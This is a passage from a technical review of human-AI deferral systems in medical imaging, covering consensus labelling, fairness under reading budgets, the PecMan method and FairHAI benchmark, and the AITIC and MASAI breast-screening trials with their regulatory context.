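Suppose three pathologists each agree with the others 85% of the time, and always guessing the most common label would be right 40% of the time. Each pathologist has a weight of 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75. A classifier that matches the majority on 76% of patches has a weight of (1 − 0.24/0.60) × √3 = 1.04. If pathologists match the majority 92.5% of the time, the algorithm converts each of their answers into probabilities of 92.5% for the chosen label and 2.5% for each of the other three.

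| | Weight | "Serrated" | "Adenoma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, answers "serrated" | 0.75 | 92.5% | 2.5% |
| Reader B, answers "serrated" | 0.75 | 92.5% | 2.5% |
| Reader C, answers "adenoma" | 0.75 | 2.5% | 92.5% |
| Classifier | 1.04 | 5% | 90% |
| Weighted average | | 44% | 51% |

The consensus label is "adenoma", although two of the three pathologists disagree, so the gate is trained to treat their answers as wrong. CL2DC keeps only images whose consensus label has a confidence above 50%. If the classifier had given "adenoma" 85% and "serrated" 10%, the confidence would have been 49%, and CL2DC would have dropped the patch from training. The filter removes doubtful labels, but also many of the images on which the choice of reader matters most.

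The method is partly circular, because each reader's answer helps to determine the label used to judge that reader. The effect is small when readers' errors are independent. If three such readers each make errors on 10% of images in a yes-or-no task, each agrees with the majority 91% of the time, 1 point above their true accuracy. Shared errors are a bigger problem. If all three pathologists mistake the same growth for something harmless, the mistake counts as correct. If only one specialist recognises it, that specialist usually counts as wrong, and the gate learns to send such images to someone else.

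The Chaoyang, MiceBone and chest X-ray tests took the majority vote as the correct label, as the earlier Chaoyang tests did. With three readers, a pathologist is then counted as right whenever at least one colleague agrees, so the third Chaoyang pathologist's 99% accuracy shows only how often that happened. The other two had accuracies of 91% and 88%, so they must have disagreed with each other on roughly 21% of patches. On nearly all of those, the third pathologist's vote decided which label was correct. When CL2DC succeeded in finding this pathologist, it was therefore partly finding the person whose vote settled the disputes.

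The labels for the skin lesions, galaxies and CIFAR-100 photographs did not depend on the readers being tested, but those readers were simulated. None of the seven tests combines real readers with independently established labels. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) lists such labels among the often unfeasible requirements of learning to defer. Mammogram studies can get them from later biopsies. A colon slide often comes from a biopsy itself, so an independent label might require a larger panel of pathologists who don't work with the system, or years of follow-up.

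## Skin, breast and chest images: the budget and differences between patient groups

A system that is accurate on average can still do badly for one group of patients, such as women or people over 55. Under a budget, most patients get only the model's answer, so which images clinicians read also affects how errors are divided between groups.

Suppose a department has 500 images of men and 500 of women, and time for 200 readings. The model is wrong on 4% of the men's images and 12% of the women's. For simplicity, the gate uses only the patient's sex and assigns readings to the group where they prevent the most errors.

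| | Clinician equally good for both | Clinician also weak on women's images |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's error rate, men and women | 3% and 3% | 3% and 11.5% |
| Errors prevented per 100 readings, men and women | 1 and 9 | 1 and 0.5 |
| The 200 readings go to | women | men |
| System's error rate, men and women | 4% and 8.4% | 3.6% and 12% |

Without any readings, the gap between the groups is 8 percentage points. The same rule narrows it to 4.4 points in the first case and widens it to 8.4 in the second. The British mammogram test resembled the first case, because CoDoC deferred more images of women over 70 even though age was not one of its inputs.

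A gate that relies on the model's confidence can also miss the group on which the model is less accurate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested models that withhold low-confidence answers. One test, on detecting pleural effusion, used 156,848 CheXpert X-rays. Doctors often treat an effusion with a chest tube, and models can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. The model did worst on patients with an effusion but no tube or other device, whose condition may still be undiagnosed.

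Lower coverage raised the model's average accuracy on the cases it kept, but accuracy in this group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. The model made many of its errors in this group with high confidence, so a confidence threshold kept them. Jones and colleagues then trained models to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. This made accuracy more equal across groups at full coverage, and withholding answers then raised accuracy in the weakest group too.

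### A penalty for unequal error rates

Madras and colleagues had already included fairness in their 2017 method. They added a penalty to the loss of the whole system:

α × ½ × (gap in false-alarm rates + gap in miss rates),

where α sets how much fairness counts. If the system misses 10% of cancers in women and 6% in men, and raises false alarms for 5% of healthy women and 3% of healthy men, the penalty is α times 3 percentage points. Because it covers the clinician's answers as well as the model's, the gate can compensate for a biased clinician. In one test, the researchers trained a simulated decision-maker with α at −0.1, which rewarded unequal error rates. The gate responded by deferring the two groups at different rates.

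Zhang and colleagues object that this method requires each patient's group at test time. That is true of the version with cut-offs, which are set separately for each group. The version with a trained gate requires the group during training, to calculate the penalty. In its test on criminal records, where the groups were racial, the listed inputs did not include race.

### PecMan's three training stages

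PecMan, the system in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis*, handles group differences with a separate classifier for each group. It uses group labels only during training.

The first stage trains a shared backbone, a network that converts an image into a list of features. It uses a loss called Fair Identity Scaling, from Luo, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *FairVision*. This multiplies each image's ordinary loss by

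(1 − c) × individual weight + c × group weight,

with c = 0.5. The individual weight is larger for images with a high loss. The group weight is larger for groups whose losses differ more from those of the whole training batch.

As written, the formula has two odd effects. First, it almost removes the emphasis on difficult images, because the individual weights add up to one over all images in a batch, while the group weights add up to one over the groups. In a batch of 64 images and two groups, the average individual weight is 0.016 and the average group weight is 0.5. Second, a group gets a larger weight when its losses are further from the batch's, whether they are higher or lower. If 80% of a batch are men with a loss of 0.6 and 20% are women with a loss of 0.2, the women's losses are further from the batch's, so the women get the larger group weight although the model already does better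 for them.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the backbone and add one classification layer per group, trained only on that group's images. Here c is zero, so only the individual weights count. The men's and women's classifiers therefore differ only in their last layer.

The third stage trains a gate and a consolidator, again with c = 0.5. The gate takes only the image as input and assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each classifier and to the clinician. The consolidator receives every prediction multiplied by its number and computes the final diagnosis. In use, the system rounds each number to 0 or 1, so it either includes a prediction or leaves it out.

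Zhang and colleagues give four skin-lesion examples.

| Patient | Men's classifier | Women's classifier | Clinician | Sources used | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.73, malignant | 0.82, malignant | 0.57, malignant | all three | malignant |
| Man | 0.76, benign | 0.42, malignant | 0.42, benign | men's classifier | benign |
| Man | 0.63, malignant | 0.77, benign | 0.53, malignant | all three | malignant |
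| Woman | 0.21, malignant | 0.85, benign | 0.61, malignant | women's classifier, clinician | benign |

All four final answers are correct. The gate's numbers add up to between 1.60 and 2.12 per image, so they are not shares of a single total, although the paper describes them as selection probabilities. If they were shares, at most one could exceed 0.5, so the system could not combine sources.

### What the collaboration budget counts

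During the third stage, training has to satisfy

average over all images of (g₁ + … + g_A) ≥ ε,

where g₁ to g_A are the gate's numbers for the A group classifiers. Zhang and colleagues call ε the collaboration budget and define it as the minimum proportion of cases that the AI models analyse. Elsewhere they treat 1 − ε as the proportion that clinicians analyse, and they define coverage as the proportion that the AI handles without a clinician. These definitions agree only if no image goes to both.

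PecMan is designed to send some images to both the model and the clinician, and the constraint does not include the clinician's number. These invented policies for two groups show what the formula allows.

| Sources used | Left side of the constraint | Images a clinician reads | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers and the clinician on every image | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| One classifier and the clinician on every image | 1 | 100% | 0% |
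| Both classifiers on half the images, the clinician alone on the rest | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| One classifier on half the images, the clinician alone on the rest | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

The first two policies satisfy even a budget of ε = 1 while a clinician reads every image. The third leaves half of the images without any model analysis but still satisfies this budget, because using both classifiers on one image counts twice. In the four skin examples, the left side averages 1.30, and the clinician takes part in three of them.

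A department that wants to save reading time needs a limit on the clinician's own number, such as

average of g_clinician ≤ 1 − ε.

Even then, rounding can change the workload, as it did with CL2DC. The clinician's numbers in the four examples average 0.53, but after rounding the clinician reads 75% of the images.

In the skin-lesion test, the share of images that PecMan sent to clinicians followed the budget, so the program probably imposes a limit that the printed formula lacks. At ε = 0.5, 34.7% of the test images went to the classifier for the patient's own sex and 14.6% to the other one, which leaves about 50.7% for the clinician. The matching classifier thus received 70% of the images that went to a classifier. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because each classifier also did adequately on the other sex. But this breakdown lists only one destination for each image, so it doesn't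 show how often the system combined a clinician's answer with a model's.

### The FairHAI benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested PecMan on FairHAI, a benchmark they built from four public datasets. Each dataset has two possible labels, two patient groups and a simulated clinician.

| Dataset | Images | Task | Groups | Clinician's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 9,948 | benign or malignant | men, women | 98% |
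| CMMD, mammograms | 5,152 | cancer or no cancer | up to 55, over 55 | 92% up to 55, 98% over 55 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 222,793 | any finding or none | men, women | 95% |
| MIMIC-CXR, chest X-rays | 370,955 | any finding or none | white, non-white | 95% |

The main fairness measure is the equity-scaled AUC, which lowers the AUROC when the groups' own AUROCs differ from the overall one:

equity-scaled AUC = AUROC / (1 + group differences).

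Published versions of the formula differ in the last term. *FairEnc* (2026) adds up the groups' differences from the overall AUROC, whereas *Fair Distillation* (2024) averages them. With an overall AUROC of 0.90 and group values of 0.92 and 0.86, the first version gives 0.849 and the second 0.874. Groups with equal AUROCs can still have different numbers of missed cancers, because AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off. *FairEnc* therefore also reports the largest gap in sensitivity or false-alarm rate, which is closer to the penalty used by Madras and colleagues.

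The next table gives, in percent, the area under the curve of AUROC against coverage, then the same area for the equity-scaled AUC. Fair L2D is a version of the method by Madras and colleagues. FairDi, from *Fair Distillation*, trains a fair model without a gate, so its score comes from only two points, the model alone and the clinician alone.

| Method | Skin lesions | Mammograms | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
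| FairDi | 95.92, 95.61 | 91.03, 87.57 | 91.43, 91.03 |
| Fair L2D | 93.97, 93.61 | 91.95, 88.57 | 90.97, 90.84 |
| LECODU | 94.60, 94.44 | 92.12, 88.63 | 91.20, 90.96 |
| PecMan | 97.63, 97.21 | 92.91, 89.70 | 93.01, 92.22 |

PecMan had the highest scores on every dataset. On CheXpert, its equity-scaled area was 93.54%, compared with 92.12% for LECODU. Across the four datasets, it scored 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points higher than the next-best method on this measure.

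PecMan's higher equity scores on MIMIC-CXR and skin lesions come from higher overall accuracy, which outweighed somewhat larger differences between groups. On MIMIC-CXR, group differences lowered PecMan's score by 0.79 points (from 93.01 to 92.22), LECODU's by 0.24 and Fair L2D's by 0.13. On skin lesions, PecMan's score also fell more than those of the other three methods. On mammograms, it fell the least, by 3.21 points compared with 3.38 to 3.49 for the others.

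For an ordinary classifier on CheXpert, the paper's equity-scaled area is 91.56%, higher than the unscaled area of 91.21%. Neither version of the formula can raise a score, because both divide by a number that is at least 1, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different formula.

The benchmark also divides patients in only one way at a time. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, warn that looking at sex or age in isolation can miss hidden groups that are more informative about a model's errors. For example, splitting the CheXpert X-rays by sex would not single out the patients with an effusion but no device. Finer groups make PecMan harder to maintain, because combining two sexes, two age groups and two racial categories would require eight classifiers, each with fewer training images.

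### Clinicians who make mistakes at random

The simulated clinicians' error rate is about 3 percentage points lower than the backbone model's. Zhang and colleagues base this gap on a review of fracture detection, and it may not hold for skin lesions or mammograms. The clinicians' errors are random and, like those of Mozannar and Sontag's simulated radiologist, don't depend on how difficult an image is.

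Random errors are easier to correct than errors concentrated on difficult images. Suppose a model is almost certain, and right, on 900 of 1,000 skin images, and the other 100 are difficult. A clinician with 98% accuracy makes 20 errors. If they fall at random, about 18 are on the 900 easy images, where a consolidator can safely overrule the clinician. If all 20 fell on the difficult images, the consolidator could correct far fewer. Random errors probably explain part of why PecMan beat every other method at 0% coverage, where it merges the clinician's answer with the classifiers' predictions.

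The simulation also affects the fairness results. On three of the datasets, the simulated clinician is equally accurate for both groups, so deferring more images from the group the model classifies less well tends to narrow the gap, as in the first column of the opening example. Only the mammogram test includes a clinician who is less accurate for one group. A simulated clinician with a fixed error rate also can't reproduce how a real reader's accuracy may change with the mix of cases. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) argues that when one diagnosis is rare, gates tend to defer a disproportionate number of those cases, and that seeing so many of them may alter a clinician's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is not a full model of clinical behaviour.

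### What the two propositions prove

The paper supports PecMan's design with two propositions. The first bounds regret, the extra expected loss compared with the best single source for an image. If the consolidator's loss is at most a weighted average of its sources' losses, plus an error term δ, then its regret is at most the weighted average of the sources' regrets, plus δ.

This follows almost directly from the assumption, and it doesn't show that using several sources is better than choosing one. If three sources have expected losses of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 and equal weights, the proposition allows a regret of 0.10 plus δ, while a gate that wrongly chose the second source would have a regret of 0.05. The proposition also sets no limit on δ, which could be large for a poorly trained consolidator. Zhang and colleagues concede that regret need not fall on every image, but say that it falls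 on average when the best source is uncertain, which the bound doesn't prove either.

The second proposition leaves out the consolidator and assumes that the gate's expected loss on each image is close to that of the best source. The gap between groups is then at most the gap under ideal routing plus the larger of the groups' average routing errors. But error rates can differ between groups even under ideal routing. Suppose a clinician who reads every image is wrong on 10% of men's images and 12% of women's, and ideal routing lowers these rates to 4% and 11%. Both groups benefit, but the gap grows from 2 to 7 percentage points.

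A budget makes the assumption harder to meet. In the first column of the opening example, the clinician is the best source for everyone, with a 3% error rate, so ideal routing would leave no gap. With only 200 readings, the women's error rate is 8.4%, a routing error of 5.4 points. The proposition guarantees that the gap is at most 5.4 points, and the actual gap is 4.4. The proposition doesn't give a formula for how the gap changes with coverage, and it assumes that the gate's numbers are weights that add up to one, but the numbers in the skin examples don't.

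Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that if a system combining a human and a model beats both on average, it can't improve on the human for every type of case. The proof assumes that the system's loss on each type lies between the human's and the model's. In their example, doctors grading the severity of a disease are off by 1.15 grades on one type of record and 0.35 on another. With a model's help, the errors become 0.44 and 0.46, so the error rises on the second type although the average falls.

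An ideal deferral gate would avoid that harm by leaving the second type of case to the doctors, but those patients would still gain nothing. Merging answers can benefit patients of every type if the merged answer is better than both sources on each type of case. A demographic group such as women includes many types of cases, so every group can still benefit on average.

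## Two breast-screening trials: clearing low-risk mammograms and varying the number of readers

Nearly all the results so far come from simulated clinicians or from readings that clinicians had made before any gate existed. Two breast-screening trials instead applied simple routing rules to mammograms as they arrived for radiologists to read. In the Spanish trial, AITIC, a model cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. In the Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), one or two radiologists read each mammogram, depending on the model's score.

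Both trials applied fixed cut-offs to the risk score of the same commercial model, Transpara 1.7. Neither used a learned gate like CoDoC, which estimates how accurate radiologists are at each score. They are still the closest prospective test of the ideas in the previous sections, because they used the score to decide in advance who would read each image, and the radiologists knew this. MASAI also followed the women for two years.

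### Double reading, recall and interval cancer

Double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, is standard across European screening programmes, including those in Germany and Britain. In the part of Sweden where MASAI took place, the second radiologist sees the first one's opinion, and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting. If the radiologists remain suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests. A recall that doesn't lead to a cancer diagnosis is a false alarm.

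The second reading finds few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Some of these tumours grew after the mammogram, some were present but not visible on it, and some were visible but overlooked. According to Lång and colleagues, 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram when radiologists look at it again. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so their frequency is an important measure of harm for any rule that reduces the number of readings.

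### One score, two rules

Transpara rates each examination from 1 to 10. The manufacturer calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score.

| Score | AITIC | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | the model clears the examination | one radiologist |
| 8 and 9 | two radiologists | one radiologist |
| 10 | two radiologists | two radiologists |

In both trials, the radiologists had AI assistance from the model, which is different from complementing. In MASAI, they saw the model's score for every examination. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the examination without the marks.

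### AITIC: almost two thirds of mammograms without a reader

The AITIC trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 in Córdoba's screening programme. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammography and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays taken at several angles. The researchers published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes it in detail.

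In this paired trial, the researchers applied both strategies to every woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each examination without the model. In the other, the model cleared 19,917 examinations (63.6%), and two radiologists read the remaining 11,384 with its support.

| | Standard double reading | Model clears scores 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
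| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False alarms | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The number of readings fell by 63.6%, the same as the share cleared, because every examination that still had readers had two.

The 15.2% rise in cancer detection has a 95% confidence interval of 6.6% to 24.4%, according to the trial's abstract, which the French Institut national du cancer (2026) reproduces. Recalls rose by 14.8%, with an interval of 9.0% to 20.6%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a relative increase of at most 5%, and the whole interval is above that limit, so the strategy failed this test. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* wrongly reports that it passed.

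The percentages imply about 220 additional recalls, for a net gain of 30 detected cancers. The extra recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones, but some 190 more healthy women were recalled. Both increases came from ordinary mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 women and recalls by 13 per 1,000. With tomosynthesis, both rates stayed about the same, while readings fell by 65.5%.

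Among the examinations the radiologists read, the rule also raised the proportion showing a cancer to at least 2%, about three times the proportion in the whole group. Under the AI strategy, they recalled about 15% of the women whose images they read, compared with 4.8% under standard reading.

### The cancers that the model cleared

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, standard reading alone found 24, and the AI strategy alone found 54. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in examinations that the model had cleared, and most of these 11 were subtle.

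That is one known cancer per 1,800 cleared examinations. But 9 of the 11 were in tomosynthesis examinations, where the rate was about one per 1,000, compared with one per 5,400 for ordinary mammography. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this unlikely would occur about 3% of the time. The model may be worse at recognising cancer on tomosynthesis, or radiologists may see subtle tumours there that they would overlook on an ordinary mammogram. In the second case, the cleared ordinary mammograms could contain more cancers that nobody found.

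A paired design is good at revealing such disagreements because both strategies assess the same women, so chance differences between two groups of patients don't affect the comparison. This is how a trial of 31,301 women could measure the change in detection more precisely than MASAI, which had more than three times as many participants. The paired design also protected the women, because standard reading caught the 11 cancers that the model had cleared.

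But the same protection means we can't learn from the trial what would have happened without it. Some of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed would have become interval cancers, and others could safely have been left until the next screening. Because doctors found and treated them, nobody can tell how many belonged to each group. The same is true of the 54 cancers that standard reading missed. Both strategies had missed any interval cancer that later developed, so we can't use interval cancers to judge which strategy is safer.

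The trial also cannot show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some of these would never cause symptoms, and treating them would harm the woman without helping her. Measuring the effect on later disease requires separate groups of women, each screened in only one way.

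### MASAI: at least one radiologist for every woman

MASAI had such groups. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Most were aged 40 to 74. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. Differences in the radiologists' skill are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

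*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the two-year follow-up results.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
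|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group scored 10 and went to two radiologists. Readings fell by 44.2%, close to the maximum of about 50% possible when someone has to read every image. The reading counts include readings at consensus meetings, which were about equally common in both groups.

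The main question was whether single reading would lead to more interval cancers. The researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20% because of the work saved. A 20% increase over the control group's rate would mean one more interval cancer per 2,800 women. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its criterion, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The claim of fewer missed cancers in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is stronger than this result allows.

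The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), fewer larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues report these differences without testing them statistically.

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, for example 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the two groups had equally many cancers to begin with, most of the additional ones would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Doctors might have found them at a later screening, when they were larger, or they might never have caused harm. The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because the measure counts all these cancers equally.

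Hernström and colleagues offer some evidence that many of the 76 additional cancers were worth finding. Of these, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, but the number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to become dangerous, did not increase. The next screening rounds could settle the question, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers than the control group if AI support mostly brought diagnoses forward.

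### The effect of routing and the effect of support

Both trials changed who read the mammograms and also gave the remaining readers new information. The routing rule should not be credited with all the additional cancers detected, because clearing a mammogram cannot find a cancer on it. The two effects can be roughly separated in AITIC because its results are paired.

| | Cancers |
|---|---|
| Found by standard double reading | 198 |
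| Missed because the model cleared the examination | −11 |
| Missed by two radiologists with AI support | −13 |
| Found only by two radiologists with AI support | +54 |
| Found by the AI strategy | 228 |

If the programme had cleared the same examinations but used the standard readings for the rest, it would have found 187 cancers, 5.6% fewer than with double reading for everyone. AI-supported reading then raised the total by 54 − 13 = 41. Some of the 54 and some of the 13 reflect ordinary disagreement, since two pairs of radiologists would not find exactly the same cancers even without a model. But chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a large difference between the two numbers.

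A programme that already had AI support for its radiologists would be choosing between clearing low-risk examinations and having two supported radiologists read them all. If two supported radiologists had also read the cleared examinations and found the same 11 cancers, the total would have been 239. Clearing would then miss about 5% of those cancers and save 64% of the readings. It would also avoid any false alarms that the radiologists would have raised on the cleared examinations. The AITIC researchers did not test supported double reading of every examination, so 239 is only an estimate.

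Such a calculation isn't possible for MASAI. Its AI group differed from the control group in several ways at once: most examinations had one reader instead of two, the radiologists saw the model's scores and marks, and they were told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they still made the final decision. The model did not process the control group's images during the trial.

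Fewer readings should, if anything, reduce cancer detection, so the increase probably came from the information and instructions the radiologists received. Routing may have contributed indirectly. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to be more alert when they knew cancer was common in a group of images, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was rare.

An earlier study from Córdoba supports this explanation. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) examined double reading with AI support, without reducing the number of readings. According to Hernström and colleagues' summary, detection with ordinary mammography rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. However, the women in the comparison group were screened earlier, so other changes over time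 could have affected the result.

How a programme uses the model also seems to matter. Hernström and colleagues cite two other prospective studies, in which detection was only 4% to 5% higher than with double reading without a model. A Swedish study added a model to a single radiologist's reading, and a Hungarian study used one in a double-reading setting. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger increase may be due to different software, or to its radiologists seeing the model's information while they were reading.

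### Two ways to save readings

AITIC had a coverage of 63.6%, close to the share that Leibig and colleagues' main rule correctly cleared on old German records. MASAI had a coverage of zero, because a radiologist looked at every image. Under a budget stated only as a minimum coverage, MASAI would count as no saving, although it removed nearly half of the readings. Screening programmes that use double reading therefore need to count readings as well as cases.

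In the safety analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered the first 80,000 women in MASAI, the cancers were unevenly distributed across the scores. The first three columns of the table come from the AI group. The last is a rough estimate of how many second readings it takes to find one more cancer. It assumes that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, as in the meta-analysis, and that these are spread across the scores in the same way as the cancers found in MASAI.

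| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer | Second readings per additional cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | about 70,000 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 2,900 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | about 190 |

Both trials eliminated second readings of mammograms with low scores, which appear to be by far the least productive readings. MASAI also dropped second readings for scores of 8 and 9, but kept first readings for scores of 1 to 7. AITIC dropped those first readings and kept the second readings for 8 and 9. AITIC's choice looks better on the estimate, because the readings it kept find a cancer about every 2,900 readings, compared with every 5,000 for those MASAI kept. This advantage is uncertain because cancers that a first reader misses are often subtle and may have lower scores than average, and the model's marks may already help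 the first reader find some of the cancers a second reader would catch.

If MASAI had also cleared scores of 1 to 7, it would have avoided 30,464 of its 46,345 readings at that stage and missed at least six of 244 cancers. Readings would have fallen by about 81% compared with the control group, instead of 44%. Six is a minimum because these are only the cancers that a single radiologist noticed, knowing the score was low. Still, the rate of 0.2 missed cancers per 1,000 cleared mammograms is almost the same as the rate for ordinary mammography in AITIC, where two radiologists read the cleared images without seeing any score.

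A first reading also has benefits that the number of cancers found per reading doesn't measure. In the safety analysis, a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. The model's only input is the image, so a programme that clears mammograms automatically would need another way to notice and act on such reports. It would also need a plan for software failures. In MASAI, the model returned no score for 0.7% of examinations, which two readers then read as usual.

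Both trials used fixed cut-offs and set no limit on the number of readings, so the workload depended on the scores. The manufacturer intended about 70% of examinations to score between 1 and 7. The actual share was 64% in AITIC and 76% in the first part of MASAI, although both used the same version of the model. The populations and equipment differed, and either could explain the gap. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year with AITIC's rule, this gap would amount to about 25,000 readings a year.

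A software update can also change the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared Transpara 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian records. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. Both gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. A programme would therefore have to recheck its cut-offs after each update.

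### Rules on clearing mammograms without a radiologist

MASAI's researchers had a radiologist read every image, partly for legal reasons. Lång and colleagues write that leaving the final decision to radiologists is a practical way to meet established medical and legal requirements, whereas using a model as the only reader raises unresolved ethical and legal questions. Allegretto reports that the AITIC researchers also call for more work on the legal and safety aspects of excluding low-risk examinations from human reading.

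As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading with AI support rather than without it, and advise against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reading. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. The second conflicts with how MASAI handled about 92% of its examinations, but the guidelines contain no recommendation on using a score to choose the number of readers, or on clearing examinations automatically with no reader. The guidelines may soon change, as the European Commission (2026) reported in May that a group of 12 experts had begun to review the recommendations on AI and draft new ones.

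Some countries are moving towards MASAI's approach. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI* reports that ten Italian scientific societies have issued non-binding guidelines under which a model's score determines whether a mammogram gets one or two readers. The guidelines also recommend against replacing the second radiologist with AI. These two recommendations are hard to reconcile, because in practice a low score replaces the second radiologist.

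British authorities have been more cautious. *Use of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, an earlier review by the UK National Screening Committee, advised against using AI in the national programme, partly because of a lack of good British studies. A large British trial, EDITH, is now examining how AI can help trained readers look for cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026).

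In the United States, the federal mammography rule in the Federal Register (2023) lists interpretation by qualified physicians as part of a high-quality service. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits what manufacturers may claim for a common class of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* quotes the agency's order, which says such software is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist" and excludes its use for triage. The order covers only that class, so it leaves open whether the FDA would authorise a different product to clear mammograms on its own. Innolitics reproduces the product description of one mammography model, MammoScreen 4, which warns against basing decisions about a patient solely on the model's analysis.

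## How clinicians use AI predictions and respond to deferred cases

The two breast-screening trials changed both who read the mammograms and what the readers knew, so they can't show how radiologists use a model's prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied only the information that came with a chest X-ray and measured how radiologists' estimates changed.

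### The same X-ray with and without a prediction

The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals, and 33 were hospital staff in Vietnam. They read the X-rays of 324 past patients at Stanford under four conditions: the X-ray alone, or the X-ray with the model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the model had used. For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

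The researchers ran three versions of the experiment. In the first, each radiologist read 60 patients, 15 in each of four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. In the second, each radiologist read 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, radiologists read 50 patients without the model and then again with it. In the last two versions, the researchers could compare the same radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the prediction.

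No definitive test exists for most of these findings, so five chest specialists set the correct answers. They saw the X-ray and the patient's history, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The main analysis covered two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The model had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18%. But on average their estimates came no closer to the correct answers, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, though part of that gain may come from agreeing with specialists who had read the same notes. The main results held when the researchers defined the correct answers in other ways, for example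 by leaving out ambiguous cases.

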